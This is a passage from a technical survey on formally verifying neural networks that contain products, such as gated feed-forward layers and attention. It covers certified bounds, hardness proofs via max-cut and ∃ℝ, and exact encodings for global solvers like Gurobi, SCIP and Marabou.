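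The most direct result is from *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025), which bounds how strongly five feed-forward layers in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model with SwiGLU layers, can amplify a change in their input. It uses auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library that α,β-CROWN is built on. Within a Euclidean ball of radius 1, the certified amplification factors range from about 1,100 in the first block to 1,900 in block 20. A change of length 0.001 could therefore move the output of block 20's feed-forward layer by up to 1.9. Combining these bounds with bounds on attention gives factors between 160,000 and 600,000 for whole blocks, which Andric calls quite loose.

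It is hard to tell how much of the looseness comes from the gate products. Andric does not compare the feed-forward factors with the largest amplification an attack can find, or explain how the library relaxed the products. The description of the extracted layers also lists two feed-forward weight matrices, but a SwiGLU layer has three. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well linear bounds work for SwiGLU.

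Interpretability research has produced related proofs. A transcoder is a simpler network that researchers train to imitate a feed-forward layer and then study in its place. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far the two can differ on a set of perturbed inputs. They build a network that feeds the same input to both and subtracts the results, then search for the smallest bound that a verifier can prove. Their attacks cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which have gated layers, but the certified results they highlight are for GPT-2, whose feed-forward layers are ungated. An appendix covers other models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. These models have attention but no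 feed-forward layers, so the proofs involve no GLU products.

Polynomial networks offer the closest match to a bilinear layer. They have no activation functions, and each stage multiplies the previous result by a new linear function of the same input z. With two stages, the hidden vector is

(W₂z) ⊙ (W₁z) + W₁z

which is a bilinear layer plus a linear term. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, built a verifier, VPN, for networks of this kind. To bound the margin g from below over a box with zᵢ in [lᵢ, uᵢ], it adds a term that is never positive inside the box:

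g(z) + α Σᵢ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ)

The sum is convex if α is at least half the size of the most negative eigenvalue of g's Hessian anywhere in the box, and gradient descent then finds its minimum. For two stages, the Hessian is constant, and α acts as a multiplier shared by all coordinates. In the example (x₁ + x₂)², the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so α = 0 and the lower bound is exactly 0. With more stages, the Hessian varies, and VPN bounds its entries by interval arithmetic, which makes α larger than necessary.

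When the bound is inconclusive, VPN halves the widest input range and tries again. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested it on three image datasets and obtained much tighter bounds than with interval arithmetic or the zonotopes of DeepT. In theory the method applies to any twice-differentiable network, which includes SwiGLU and GEGLU layers but excludes ReGLU, whose output has kinks. Splitting one input coordinate at a time is a serious obstacle for language models, where a single word vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

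Polynomial zonotopes avoid the box in another way. Unlike the zonotopes of DeepT, they keep products of the shared symbols, so they can multiply two neurons exactly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses them for attention scores, where query and key also depend on the same input. It bounds the resulting quadratic term by term, with every square in [0, 1] and every mixed product in [−1, 1]. For x times x, this gives the exact range, [0, r²]. For (x₁ + x₂)², it gives [−2, 4], because bounding each term separately allows 2x₁x₂ to be −2 while both squares are zero. The lower bound of −2 is much tighter than the −8 from separate envelopes, but the true minimum is 0.

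On a small transformer, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that a head keeps attending most to the same token. Their success rate was on average 28 percentage points above CROWN's, which they attribute to the correlations between query and key. The feed-forward layers in their models use ReLU or GELU without gates, but the multiplication rule would apply unchanged to a bilinear layer. For SwiGLU, the verifier would first have to enclose Swish, and the product would then keep whatever symbols the two factors still share. But if all 768 coordinates of one word vector may vary, a single hidden unit already has about 295,000 distinct quadratic terms, so the verifier has to keep the largest and replace the rest with intervals.

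## Why do products make exact verification hard?

Exact verification is already hard for networks without products, because ReLUs can encode logic. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) turns a logical formula with n variables and m clauses into a ReLU network with n inputs and 4n + 2m + 1 further nodes. Each clause joins three variables or their negations, such as "a or not b or c". If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. Any other input gives an output no higher than the 0-or-1 input it rounds to, so the output can reach m exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but an algorithm that always found the answer in polynomial time (time bounded by a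 fixed power of the input's size) would show that P = NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that verification is still this hard with a single hidden layer.

Products create the same difficulty without any ReLUs. Let x and y be vectors whose coordinates all range over [−1, 1], and maximise

xᵀQy = Σ Qₖₗ xₖ yₗ

for a fixed matrix Q. The sum is linear in each coordinate when the others are fixed, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. Each coordinate thus has to choose a sign, and the best choice depends on all the other signs. The maximum is the infinity-to-one norm of Q, and computing it is NP-hard, as Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, note.

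In attention, the perturbation applies to the tokens, and the query and key matrices mix their coordinates. In terms of two token vectors u and v, the score is uᵀMv, where M combines both matrices, so every coordinate of u can be multiplied by every coordinate of v. The score would be easier to bound if the queries and keys themselves varied over a box. Each query coordinate is multiplied by only one key coordinate, so the separate McCormick envelopes would add up to the exact envelope of the score.

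### A graph inside an attention score

Ataei proved that finding the worst case of a single attention head is NP-hard even when two tokens, one of them the query, vary within boxes and the values are fixed. The proof starts from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

Alon and Naor construct a matrix Q from the graph. Each edge between vertices i and j gets two rows, one with 1 in column i and −1 in column j, and the other with the signs swapped. Let yᵢ = 1 if vertex i is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. Multiplying a row by y gives 0 if the edge stays inside a group and 2 or −2 if it crosses. The vector x has one sign per row, which can be chosen to make every nonzero result positive. Each crossing edge then contributes 4, so the norm of Q is four times the maximum cut.

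Ataei stores x in some coordinates of the query token and y in other coordinates of the second token. The head's weights give the second token the score s = xᵀQy/T, where T is the sum of the absolute values of Q's entries, and give the query a score of 0 with itself. Two constant coordinates set the second token's value to 1 and the query's to 0. The head's output is then

e^s / (e^s + 1) = σ(s)

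which grows with s, so its maximum reveals the maximum cut.

For a triangle, T = 12. Two of the three edges can cross, so the norm is 8 and the largest output is σ(8/12) ≈ 0.661. If all three edges could cross, it would be σ(1) ≈ 0.731. Proving that the output stays below 0.72 therefore means proving that all three edges can't cross the same division. This is obvious for a triangle, but a verifier that could check such bounds efficiently for every graph would solve the maximum cut problem.

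Bounding each product with its own McCormick envelope gives no information about the cut. At x = y = 0, each envelope allows both 1 and −1, so the upper bound on the score is always T/T = 1. The output bound of 0.731 is the same for the triangle as for a square, whose four edges can all cross the cut.

The number of tokens stays at two, but the vectors get longer as the graph grows, and the head dimension d grows too, because the rank of M cannot exceed d. If d is fixed, this two-token problem can be solved in polynomial time. The possible queries form a d-dimensional polytope, the score is largest at one of its corners, and the best key for each corner is easy to find. But the number of corners can grow as the (d − 1)th power of the number of perturbed coordinates. For d = 64 and 768 coordinates, there can be more than 10⁹⁰ corners.

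Maximizing the output of a bilinear GLU layer over a box is NP-hard for the same reason. The layer can have one hidden unit per edge that computes (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ), and an output that sums these units. The sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every crossing edge contributes 4. The exact maximum of a bilinear GLU layer is easy to compute when the inputs lie in a Euclidean ball instead.

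### How close can an efficient method get?

Ataei shows that even a slightly loose bound can be hard to compute. The result covers heads of the same kind, with two tokens in boxes and fixed values, whose score between the tokens ranges over an interval of length 1.12 to 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method gives, for every such head, an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range.

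For this proof, Ataei divides the score by an estimate U of the norm instead of by T. To compute U, replace every sign by a unit vector and every product of signs by a dot product. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy. Since signs are a special case of unit vectors, its value is never below the norm. For example, take

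x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ − x₂y₂

The maximum is 2 when each variable is +1 or −1. Replacing the variables with unit vectors raises the maximum to 2√2 ≈ 2.83, which is reached when the vectors for y₁ and y₂ are perpendicular and the vectors for x₁ and x₂ point along the sum and difference of the y vectors. Relaxing each product separately with a McCormick envelope raises the maximum to 4.

The ratio here is √2. Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that a single constant bounds the ratio for matrices of any size. The smallest such constant is called the Grothendieck constant, and its exact value is unknown. Krivine proved an upper bound of about 1.7822 in 1977 and conjectured that it was the exact value, but later work disproved the conjecture. *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, August 2026) established the constant's first decimal digit, and in October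 Heilman and colleagues placed the constant between 1.773 and 1.7799.

Ataei uses Krivine's bound, so U is at most 1.785 times the norm, including a small allowance for numerical error. The width of the score's range is therefore between 2/1.785 ≈ 1.12 and 2. Suppose an efficient method could bound the output to within 1/200 of its range. The output's range is below 0.463 in these heads, so the error would be below 0.003. Inverting the sigmoid would give the score to within 0.021, and multiplying by U would give the norm, and hence the maximum cut, to within 3.8%. But Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the maximum cut within a factor below 17/16, an error of 6.25%, unless P = NP.

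The hardness doesn't depend on Grothendieck's constant. Every graph has a cut that contains at least half of its edges, so dividing by T would already give a score range between 1 and 2. Narrower score ranges wouldn't make these heads easier to bound either. Dividing all their scores by 100 would also shrink the output's range by a factor of almost 100, and bounds accurate to within 1/200 of that range would still reveal the cut.

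These heads stay hard to verify because their perturbed coordinates are centred on zero, which leaves only the bilinear term in the score. Ordinary tokens have nonzero starting values, so their scores also contain terms that are linear in the perturbation. As the perturbation radius shrinks, the linear terms shrink in proportion to the radius, while the bilinear term shrinks in proportion to its square. Ataei's convex relaxation of attention relies on this difference and is more accurate at small radii.

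The fraction 1/200 is also far from the best possible. The unique games conjecture concerns systems of constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where almost all constraints can hold together from systems where almost none can. OpenAI published a proof in October 2026, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that the version in the proof-checking language Lean covers the full statement. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, it is NP-hard to approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than semidefinite relaxations do.

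In the 1990s, Goemans and Williamson published an algorithm for the maximum cut problem that guarantees at least 0.878 of the optimum. Håstad's theorem left open whether an efficient algorithm could reach 16/17 ≈ 0.941. If the unique games conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than 0.878 for general graphs. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) do slightly better for graphs in which every vertex has few edges, in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*.

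For the infinity-to-one norm, the corresponding limit is Grothendieck's constant. *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) states that approximating the norm within any smaller factor is NP-hard, assuming the unique games conjecture. Ataei also presents the result as conditional, but the proof removes the condition.

This makes Ataei's theorem much stronger. If an efficient method could always bound the output to within a quarter of its range, the same argument would approximate the norm to within a factor of 1.71, which is below Grothendieck's constant. So unless P = NP, every efficient method overestimates the maximum by more than a quarter of the output's range on some of these heads. The theorem does not show how common such heads are in trained models.

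### When the worst case is easy to find

Rezazadeh and Davoodi's sorting method finds the exact worst case when the values are fixed and the scores range over a box, so the softmax is not what makes exact verification hard.

The products of attention weights and values do not cause it either, at least in a single head. Suppose the query's token is fixed while the other tokens vary independently. This happens in the first layer when an attacker can change only other words. Each score sⱼ and each value hⱼ, measured along the output direction of interest, is then a linear function of one token (plus a constant), and the output is

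( Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) hⱼ ) / ( Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) )

The output exceeds a number λ exactly when Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) is positive. Every term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and add up the results:

H(λ) = Σⱼ max e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ)

H falls as λ rises and is zero only when λ equals the largest possible output. Dinkelbach introduced this way of maximising a ratio in 1967.

As an example, let the query attend to itself, with score 0 and value 0, and to one varying token with score t and value 2 − t, for t in [−1, 1]. A higher score thus comes with a lower value. The query contributes −λ to H. For λ between 0 and 2, the other term, e^t(2 − t − λ), is largest at t = 1 − λ, where it equals e^(1−λ). Therefore

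H(λ) = e^(1−λ) − λ

which is zero at λ = 1. The largest output is 1, at t = 0. At the ends of the range, the output is only 0.81 and 0.73, so testing the corners would miss the worst case. A verifier that knew only the separate ranges would have to allow a score of 1 together with a value of 3, which gives 2.19. Adding a second token of the same kind changes the equation to 2e^(1−λ) = λ, whose solution is about 1.37.

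Finding the largest value of one term is also easy in realistic dimensions. If r coordinates of a token vary in a box, its possible (score, value) pairs form a polygon with at most 2r corners. If the token varies in an ellipsoid, the pairs form a filled ellipse, and Ataei needs to check at most five points on its boundary. The verifier then narrows down λ by bisection. It can stop at any time, because every λ with H(λ) < 0 is a valid upper bound.

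Verification over lists of word substitutions remains easy even if the query's word can change, because the verifier can fix the query to each candidate in turn and solve the resulting problem. For ten words with eight candidates each, it solves eight equations instead of testing 8¹⁰ (about a billion) sentences.

This method covers one head and one threshold. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) derives hardness for two heads from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. It also notes that one head is enough if the question is whether the output can lie strictly between two limits. Suppose the scores are fixed so that the attention weights are proportional to the numbers on the list, and each word's value can be 0 or 1. The output is then the chosen numbers' share of the total. Its maximum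 is clearly 1, but deciding whether it can come very close to one half solves the partition problem. This obstacle disappears for connected input sets such as boxes, because a continuous output takes every value between its minimum and maximum.

In a single head with one threshold, the hardness therefore comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key over a box. The box matters because its corners can encode the cuts of a graph, whereas a Euclidean ball has no corners. If two tokens vary in balls centred on zero and the values are fixed, the largest score is the largest singular value of M, restricted to the varying coordinates, times the two radii, which a computer can find efficiently. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is over balls with more keys or with varying values. This open case covers much of the published work on text, where word embeddings often vary within a Euclidean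 radius.

### Can every counterexample be written down?

A false property of a ReLU network always has a short counterexample. Katz and colleagues originally argued that one can guess the offending input and run the network on it, which leaves open whether that input can be written down briefly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* instead uses a guess of which ReLUs are active, leaving a linear program solvable in polynomial time. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) adds that if a system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one in fractions whose length is polynomial in the length of the system.

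Products can force irrational numbers. Consider a network with inputs a, b and c in [1/2, 2] and outputs

a·a − 1,  b·c − 1,  a + c − b

and ask whether all three outputs can be zero at once. The first output requires a = 1, and the other two then require b = 1 + 1/b. The only solution is b = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio, which no fraction equals.

An irrational solution can still have a short, exact description, such as "the positive solution of b² = b + 1", so irrationality alone does not take the problem out of NP. But in larger systems, each additional product can double the degree of the polynomial needed to describe a solution, and nobody knows a kind of description that always stays short and easy to check.

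The relevant complexity class is ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals. It contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) describes membership in ∃ℝ as similar to membership in NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may consist of real numbers. According to *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025), the class lies between NP and PSPACE (the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), but its exact position is open.

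For networks built from additions, products and ReLUs, such as those with bilinear or ReGLU layers, a verifier can encode the search for a counterexample by introducing one unknown per neuron and describing each operation with polynomial conditions. This places the search in the complexity class ∃ℝ, so complete verification is possible in principle, even though no finite number of splits makes these networks linear.

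The search can also be as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. Wurm cites a theorem that deciding whether a system of constraints has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete even when every variable lies in [1/2, 2] and every constraint has the form x·y = 1 or x + y = z. A single bilinear layer with biases can compute the difference between the two sides of every constraint, as the example does, so deciding whether all outputs of such a layer can be exactly zero at once is also ∃ℝ-complete. Two ReLUs per output can compute its absolute value. The sum of these absolute values is positive on the whole box exactly when the system has no solution, so the question becomes the usual one of whether a margin is always positive. Restricting the inputs to small perturbations does not make the problem easier in the worst case, because the theorem still holds when the variables' ranges shrink as any fixed power of the number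 of variables.

If a network has no nonlinear activation function and its weights are known, verification takes polynomial time. Wurm shows that if each weight may instead vary within a narrow interval, the search for a counterexample becomes ∃ℝ-complete, because each weight then multiplies an activation that is also unknown. A gated layer contains the same kind of product, with a second activation in place of the weight. Wurm concludes that no polynomial-size mixed-integer linear program can express the problem unless ∃ℝ = NP, and the same holds for the bilinear layers above.

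Attention and sigmoid gates fall outside these results because exponentials are not polynomials. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* notes that membership in ∃ℝ is unclear for the sigmoid. There may even be no algorithm for exact verification with certain smooth activations. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) links the existence of one to Tarski's open question of whether an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that involve the exponential function. For a single attention head, Ataei's theorem shows NP-hardness but does not place the problem outside NP, since the worst input in the graph construction is a corner of the box, which is easy to write down.

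Allowing a small error puts the problem back in NP. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* shows that this approximate version of reachability is NP-complete. If an input violates a property by a clear margin, a nearby input with finitely many digits violates it too. In the golden ratio example, the three-decimal values a = 1, b = 1.618 and c = 0.618 make two outputs exactly zero and the third −0.000076, so a tool with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept them as a solution.

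## How can a solver handle the products exactly?

General-purpose optimisation software can already minimise a margin that contains products, to within a small tolerance. Gurobi (commercial) and SCIP (open source) are two widely used examples. The verifier passes the network to the solver as a list of equations, and the solver computes the smallest margin.

### One equation per product

Take the gated unit from the earlier examples, in which a single input r in [−1, 1] determines both factors, x = 2 + r and y = 2r. Suppose that the margin is z − y + 0.6, where z is the product. The problem for the solver is then

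minimise z − y + 0.6

subject to x = 2 + r, y = 2r, z = xy

with −1 ≤ r ≤ 1, 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, −2 ≤ y ≤ 2, −6 ≤ z ≤ 6

Substituting for x and y turns the margin into 2r² + 2r + 0.6. Its minimum is 0.1, at r = −0.5, so the property holds. In a deep network, such substitutions would produce polynomials of very high degree. The encoding avoids this by giving every product its own variable, so that no equation is more than quadratic. For each ReLU, it adds a variable that is either 0 or 1, which selects one of the ReLU's two linear pieces. The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP).

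An attention head fits the same pattern except for the exponential in the softmax, which is not quadratic. Each query-key product and each weight-value product gets an equation of the form z = xy. The softmax division also becomes a product, aS = e, where a is the weight, e is its exponential, and S is the sum of the exponentials. The toy head with four positions and queries of length 8 needs 256 equations for its products and 16 for its divisions.

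In the gated unit, the objective and all the constraints are linear except z = xy, which makes the problem nonconvex. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The points (x, y, z) = (1, −2, −2) and (3, 2, 6) satisfy z = xy, but their midpoint (2, 0, 2) does not.

As a result, an optimiser that moves step by step towards smaller margins can stop too early. The margin y − z + 3 equals 3 − 2r − 2r², and every small step away from r = −1 raises it above 3. An optimiser that starts there would report 3, although the margin at r = 1 is −1. Gurobi's *quadratic constraints* page warns that other nonconvex solvers often find only such local optima, whereas Gurobi searches the whole space and computes a lower bound that is valid everywhere.

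Attention scores remain nonconvex after training. The score that a token gives itself is a quadratic function of the token's vector, and it is convex only if its symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, examined all 9,512 heads of 14 language models. In every head, the number of positive eigenvalues and the number of negative eigenvalues both equal the head dimension. O'Desky also proves that almost every choice of query and key matrices has this property if the head dimension is at most half the embedding dimension.

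### Relax, split, repeat

Global solvers find the minimum by spatial branch and bound, which splits the ranges of continuous variables. A relaxation gives a lower bound on the minimum, and the margin at any allowed input gives an upper bound. *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (Bestuzheva, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) describes how SCIP does this.

SCIP first tightens the variables' ranges by interval arithmetic, working through each equation in both directions. It then replaces each nonlinear equation with linear inequalities and solves the resulting linear program. For products, both SCIP and Gurobi typically use the McCormick inequalities, according to *Enhancing Quadratic Programming Solvers via Quadratic Nonconvex Reformulation* (2025). The solver discards a subproblem if its lower bound is at least the smallest margin found so far. Otherwise it splits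 the range of one variable and repeats the procedure on both parts.

In the example, the first relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.4 at r = 0, where the true margin is 0.6. The solver splits the range of x at 2 (r = 0) and later at 1.5 (r = −0.5).

| Range of r | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest margin found so far |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
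| −1 to −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two bounds meet at 0.1 after two splits. A verifier that needs only the sign of the margin can stop once every remaining lower bound is positive or once it finds an input with a negative margin.

From x ≤ 2, the solver deduces r ≤ 0 and then y ≤ 0. Without this tightening, y would keep its full range and the lower bound for the left half would be −0.73 instead of −0.4. SCIP can also tighten a variable's range by minimising and maximising the variable over the linear relaxation. This usually gives narrower ranges but requires solving two more linear programs per variable.

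Each split also changes the linear program, because the coefficients of the McCormick inequalities depend on the ranges of x and y. In slides on its nonconvex solver, Gurobi (2020) compares two ways to update the program. Overwriting the old coefficients keeps the program small, but in the worst case the linear solver has to start from scratch. Adding the new inequalities to the old ones lets the solver continue from its previous solution, but the program grows and contains redundant constraints.

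### How many pieces a product needs

The example's box has an area of 8, so the worst error of its McCormick envelope is 8/4 = 2. To reduce the error to 0.01, the solver must split the box into pieces with an area of at most 0.04, which takes 8/0.04 = 200 pieces, whichever factor it splits. If it instead halves every piece in each round, the error also halves each round and falls below 0.01 after eight rounds, with 256 pieces.

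The solver needs far fewer pieces when the factors depend on each other. If it cuts the range of r into N equal parts and tightens both factors, each part's box is N times narrower in both directions and its error is 2/N², so fifteen parts are enough. The other pieces of the original box correspond to no actual input, so the solver doesn't have to examine them.

Independent products are much harder. Suppose an attention score adds eight products like this one, and all sixteen factors vary independently. Cutting each product's box into 200 pieces gives 200⁸ combinations, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸. A solver avoids most of them because it splits only where the lower bound is still inconclusive. But the problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

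### Fixing the pieces in advance

Piecewise McCormick relaxation divides one factor's range before the solver starts and lets yes-or-no variables select the piece. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, for which solvers are more mature. Divide the range of x at points a₀ < a₁ < … < a_N and give piece k a variable b_k that is 0 or 1. The constraints are

Σ b_k = 1

x = Σ x_k, with aₖ₋₁ b_k ≤ x_k ≤ a_k b_k

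y = Σ y_k, with l_y b_k ≤ y_k ≤ u_y b_k

z ≥ Σ ( l_y x_k + aₖ₋₁ y_k − aₖ₋₁ l_y b_k )

and three more inequalities for z, one for each remaining McCormick plane. For every piece with b_k = 0, both x_k and y_k are zero, so only the selected piece contributes, and z has to satisfy that piece's envelope. With N equal pieces, the worst error is w_x w_y/(4N).

In the example, two pieces raise the lower bound from −1.4 to −0.73. The bound is valid for any number of pieces, but if it stays negative, the verifier must use more pieces and solve again. Spatial branch and bound instead adds pieces only where the current bound is too loose.

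When several products share a factor, the solver can split that factor into pieces once and reuse them. In the toy attention head, each of the 32 query coordinates occurs in four products and each of the 16 attention weights in eight. Splitting each coordinate and weight into ten pieces takes 480 yes-or-no variables, compared with 2,560 if each of the 256 products had its own pieces. The binary-digit method described earlier reduces the number further, because eight binary digits can select one of 256 pieces.

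### Exact up to a tolerance

Gurobi guarantees a global optimum "subject to tolerances". One tolerance sets how close the lower and upper bounds must be for the solver to stop. Another sets how much a solution may violate a constraint, usually around 10⁻⁶. In Gurobi's *MISOCP Example with Portfolio Optimization*, a returned solution violates a constraint by about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the default.

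Later layers can magnify such a violation. If z differs from xy by 10⁻⁶ and a weight multiplies z by 10,000, the margin is off by 0.01. Bestuzheva and colleagues report a related problem in SCIP. Versions before 8 replaced the original constraints with equations for auxiliary variables, so a solution could satisfy the new equations within the tolerance but violate the original constraints by more than the tolerance. SCIP 8 keeps the original constraints to avoid this.

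A wrong proof is more serious than a wrong counterexample, because the verifier can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but no single input can confirm that a bound holds everywhere. Ataei found invalid bounds in a preliminary run on synthetic attention heads. In 230 of 60,154 semidefinite programs, the solver's supposed upper bound was below the value at a feasible point, by up to 0.00066. These programs were convex relaxations without splitting, so rounding and early stopping can invalidate a bound even in the easier part of the computation.

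A verifier can repair such a bound by recomputing it from the solver's multipliers. In the first relaxation of the example, the two lower McCormick planes give the lower bounds −1.4 − 2r and −1.4 + 6r on the margin. Adding 0.75 times the first to 0.25 times the second cancels r and leaves −1.4. If the solver instead returns the slightly wrong multipliers 0.7499 and 0.2501, the sum is −1.4 + 0.0008r, which is at least −1.4008 for every r in the range. This bound is still sound, because any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound.

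Ataei's version of this repair for semidefinite programs loosened the bounds on GPT-2 heads by a median of only 2 × 10⁻⁷. It allows for rounding errors in the repair itself, though Ataei notes that this is still not a proof in the sense of interval arithmetic.

### A whole transformer as an MIQCP

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, encoded a complete small transformer and used Gurobi 9.5 to find the smallest input change that alters the predicted class. The size of that change is the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, rather than a lower bound on it.

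Gurobi has accepted equations such as z = xy since version 9.0, but before version 11 it replaced exponentials with a fixed chain of line segments, according to Gurobi's support page. Liao and colleagues avoided the exponential by using sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

aⱼ = max(sⱼ − τ, 0)

The threshold is the number that makes the weights sum to one. For the scores 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, the threshold is −0.05 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Softmax would give weights of 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so yes-or-no variables can represent it exactly. Only products and a division remain as quadratic constraints. As in the transformer verifier of 2020, the models' layer normalisation omits the division by the standard deviation.

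To find τ, the encoding sorts the scores, counts how many weights are positive and divides by that count. Sorting ten scores takes a 10 × 10 matrix of yes-or-no variables. With ten queries in each of two heads, sorting takes 2,000 of the roughly 2,500 yes-or-no variables in the whole problem.

A shorter encoding could treat τ as an unknown and have the solver find it from the condition that the weights, max(sⱼ − τ, 0), sum to one. Exactly one τ satisfies this condition, because the sum decreases as τ rises for as long as it is positive. This encoding would need one yes-or-no variable per weight, or 200 in total. It would also close a tiny gap in the original encoding, whose counting step excludes any input for which one of the tested quantities lies strictly between 0 and 10⁻⁶.

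Two heuristics speed up the search. The first computes tighter ranges for the attention weights. A weight is smallest when its own score is at its minimum and all the others are at their maximum, and largest in the opposite case. These ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as [0, 1]. The second divides the allowed changes into shells by size and searches the innermost shell first, because small changes keep every variable's range narrow and counterexamples often lie close to the original input. If time runs out, the shells already searched still give a certified radius.

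The test application was a lane departure warning. The transformer took 14 measurements, such as speed and distance to the lane centre, at each of ten time steps and predicted whether a car would leave its lane within a second, and in which direction. It had one layer, two heads with queries of length 4 and a feed-forward width of 8. Even though only the last time step could change, the problem had about 4,000 linear and 700 quadratic constraints. The table shows results for five inputs, with changes of up to 0.05.

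| Heuristics | Mean seconds | Longest run, seconds | Mean number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,367 | 3,603 | 9.3 million |
| Ordinary interval bounds | 1,704 | 3,605 | 5.4 million |
| Interval bounds with sparsemax ranges | 950 | 2,937 | 3.1 million |
| Shells of width 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 | 0.3 million |
| Sparsemax ranges and shells of width 0.01 | 223 | 644 | 0.5 million |
| Sparsemax ranges and shells of width 0.001 | 853 | 3,609 | 1.7 million |

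The best combination was about ten times faster than using no heuristics. The true speedup may be larger, because some runs without heuristics stopped at a time limit of about an hour. The best shell width varied between inputs, and five inputs are too few to recommend a width.

Liao and colleagues then compared the transformer with an ordinary ReLU network of similar size, which had slightly lower accuracy (97.5% against 98.3%). On 60 inputs, the transformer was more robust in 26 cases and less robust in 32, with two ties, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second test, they trained five networks of each kind and checked whether 20 inputs per network were robust to changes of size up to 0.01. The ordinary networks were robust in all 100 cases, but the transformers in only 69. Since the verification is exact, looser bounds for the transformers cannot explain this gap. However,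 the result comes from a single dataset and very small models.

### Encodings with softmax

Since version 12, Gurobi has accepted equations that combine several nonlinear functions, so a verifier no longer has to replace softmax. SCIP also supports products, powers and exponentials, which are enough to express the sigmoid and tanh gates of an LSTM and the Swish function in SwiGLU. These functions add a second source of error to each relaxation, and the solver has to split their input ranges too.

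Ataei used Gurobi 13 in this way to compute reference values for synthetic attention heads. The encoding writes each weight as aⱼ = exp(sⱼ − τ) and requires the weights to sum to one, which removes the division. The token vectors had 8 coordinates, the queries had 4, and each head attended to two to four tokens. The solver stopped at a relative gap of 10⁻⁶ or a time limit of 300 seconds (90 seconds for larger perturbations). For GPT-2's heads, Ataei computed exact worst cases only when the query was fixed, using a specialised method. When the query could vary, the reference was the best value that local search found.

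*Mixed-Integer Non-linear Formulation for Optimisation over Trained Transformer Models*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, encodes trained transformers for global optimisation and includes a verification problem among its three case studies. Solving took under three minutes for small models, but the method quickly became impractical for larger ones. In both works, the solver can process the operations in a transformer, but the number of products limits the size of model it can handle.

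### Products in SMT-based verifiers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic to decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. In verification, a solution is a counterexample.

Marabou, a leading verifier of this kind (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*), accepts bilinear terms, tightens their ranges and relaxes them with linear constraints. But its complete search splits into cases only for piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. It can therefore prove a property of a network with products if the relaxation is tight enough, but it cannot settle every such property.

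Marabou also has a refinement mode that adds linear constraints when the relaxation produces an impossible solution. This mode supports only sigmoid and tanh, though Wu and colleagues say that it can be extended. For a product z = xy, the solver might propose x = 2, y = 0 and z = −2, although the true product is 0. The verifier could then add the rule that z ≥ 2y whenever x − 2 and y have the same sign. This rule holds because (x − 2)y is then nonnegative, and it excludes the proposed solution. Checking the signs splits the box at x = 2 and y = 0, as spatial branch and bound would.

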